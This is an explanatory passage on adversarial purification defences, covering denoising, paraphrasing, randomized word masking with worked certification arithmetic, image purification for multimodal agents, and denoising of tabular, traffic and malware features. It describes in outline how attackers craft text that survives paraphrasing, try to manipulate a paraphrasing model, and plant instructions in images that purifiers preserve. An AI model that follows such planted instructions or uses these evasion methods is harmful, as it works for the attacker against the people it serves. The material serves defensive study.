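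Denoising assumes that removing fine detail leaves an input's meaning intact. This assumption is weak for text, because a single "not" can reverse a sentence. Denoising also assumes that adversarial inputs differ from natural data, which is true of jumbled strings but not of a harmful request in fluent language. A good paraphrase of such a request preserves its meaning. An attacker who knows that a paraphraser is in use can also look for wording that keeps its effect after paraphrasing, or try to influence the paraphraser itself, since it is a language model reading the attacker's text.

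Masking without refilling can provide a guarantee. Suppose a system classifies many copies of a 20-word review, each showing only five randomly chosen words, and takes a majority vote. If an attacker replaces one word, only the 25% of copies that show it can change labels, so the vote stays correct if more than 75% of copies were classified correctly before the attack. With two replaced words, 45% of copies show at least one of them, so more than 95% must have been classified correctly. With three, 60% do, so no guarantee is possible. Showing fewer words protects against more replacements but makes each copy harder to classify.

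If a model reads both images and text, an operator can purify the images as usual, but this does not remove harmful requests from the text. A purifier is also likely to preserve legible writing in an image, including instructions placed there by an attacker. In the shop-page tests from *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, the diffusion purifier gave limited protection even against ordinary pixel perturbations once the attack took the purifier into account.

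### Tables, network traffic and malware features

A row in a table mixes different kinds of values, such as an amount, a date and a country. A denoiser can round the numbers into bins or replace suspicious values with those of similar records. It can average amounts, but for categories such as country it has to take the most common value. It also needs a measure of similarity that weighs a difference of 100 dollars against a difference in country.

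A denoised table record must still be one that could exist. Suppose a record of network traffic lists 11 packets, 6,600 bytes and an average packet size of 600 bytes. Rounding these separately to the nearest 10, 1,000 and 100 gives 10 packets, 7,000 bytes and an average of 600, but the average of 7,000 bytes over 10 packets is 700. The denoiser should round the first two values and recompute the average from them. Otherwise, the classifier receives a combination that never occurred in its training data and may mislabel harmless traffic.

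Attackers face similar constraints. Someone disguising malware can usually add unused data to a file but can't delete the code that does the harm. Capping the size of each change, as is done for pixels, describes these constraints poorly because some features can rise almost without limit while others can't fall at all. Rounding does little to protect a feature that the attacker can raise freely, because the attacker can just raise it enough to reach the next bin.

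The natural-data assumption can also work against the defender. Fraud and intrusions are rare, so the records most similar to a fraudulent payment may mostly be legitimate. Replacing the payment's unusual values with values from those records would make it look legitimate, even if nobody had altered it to evade detection.
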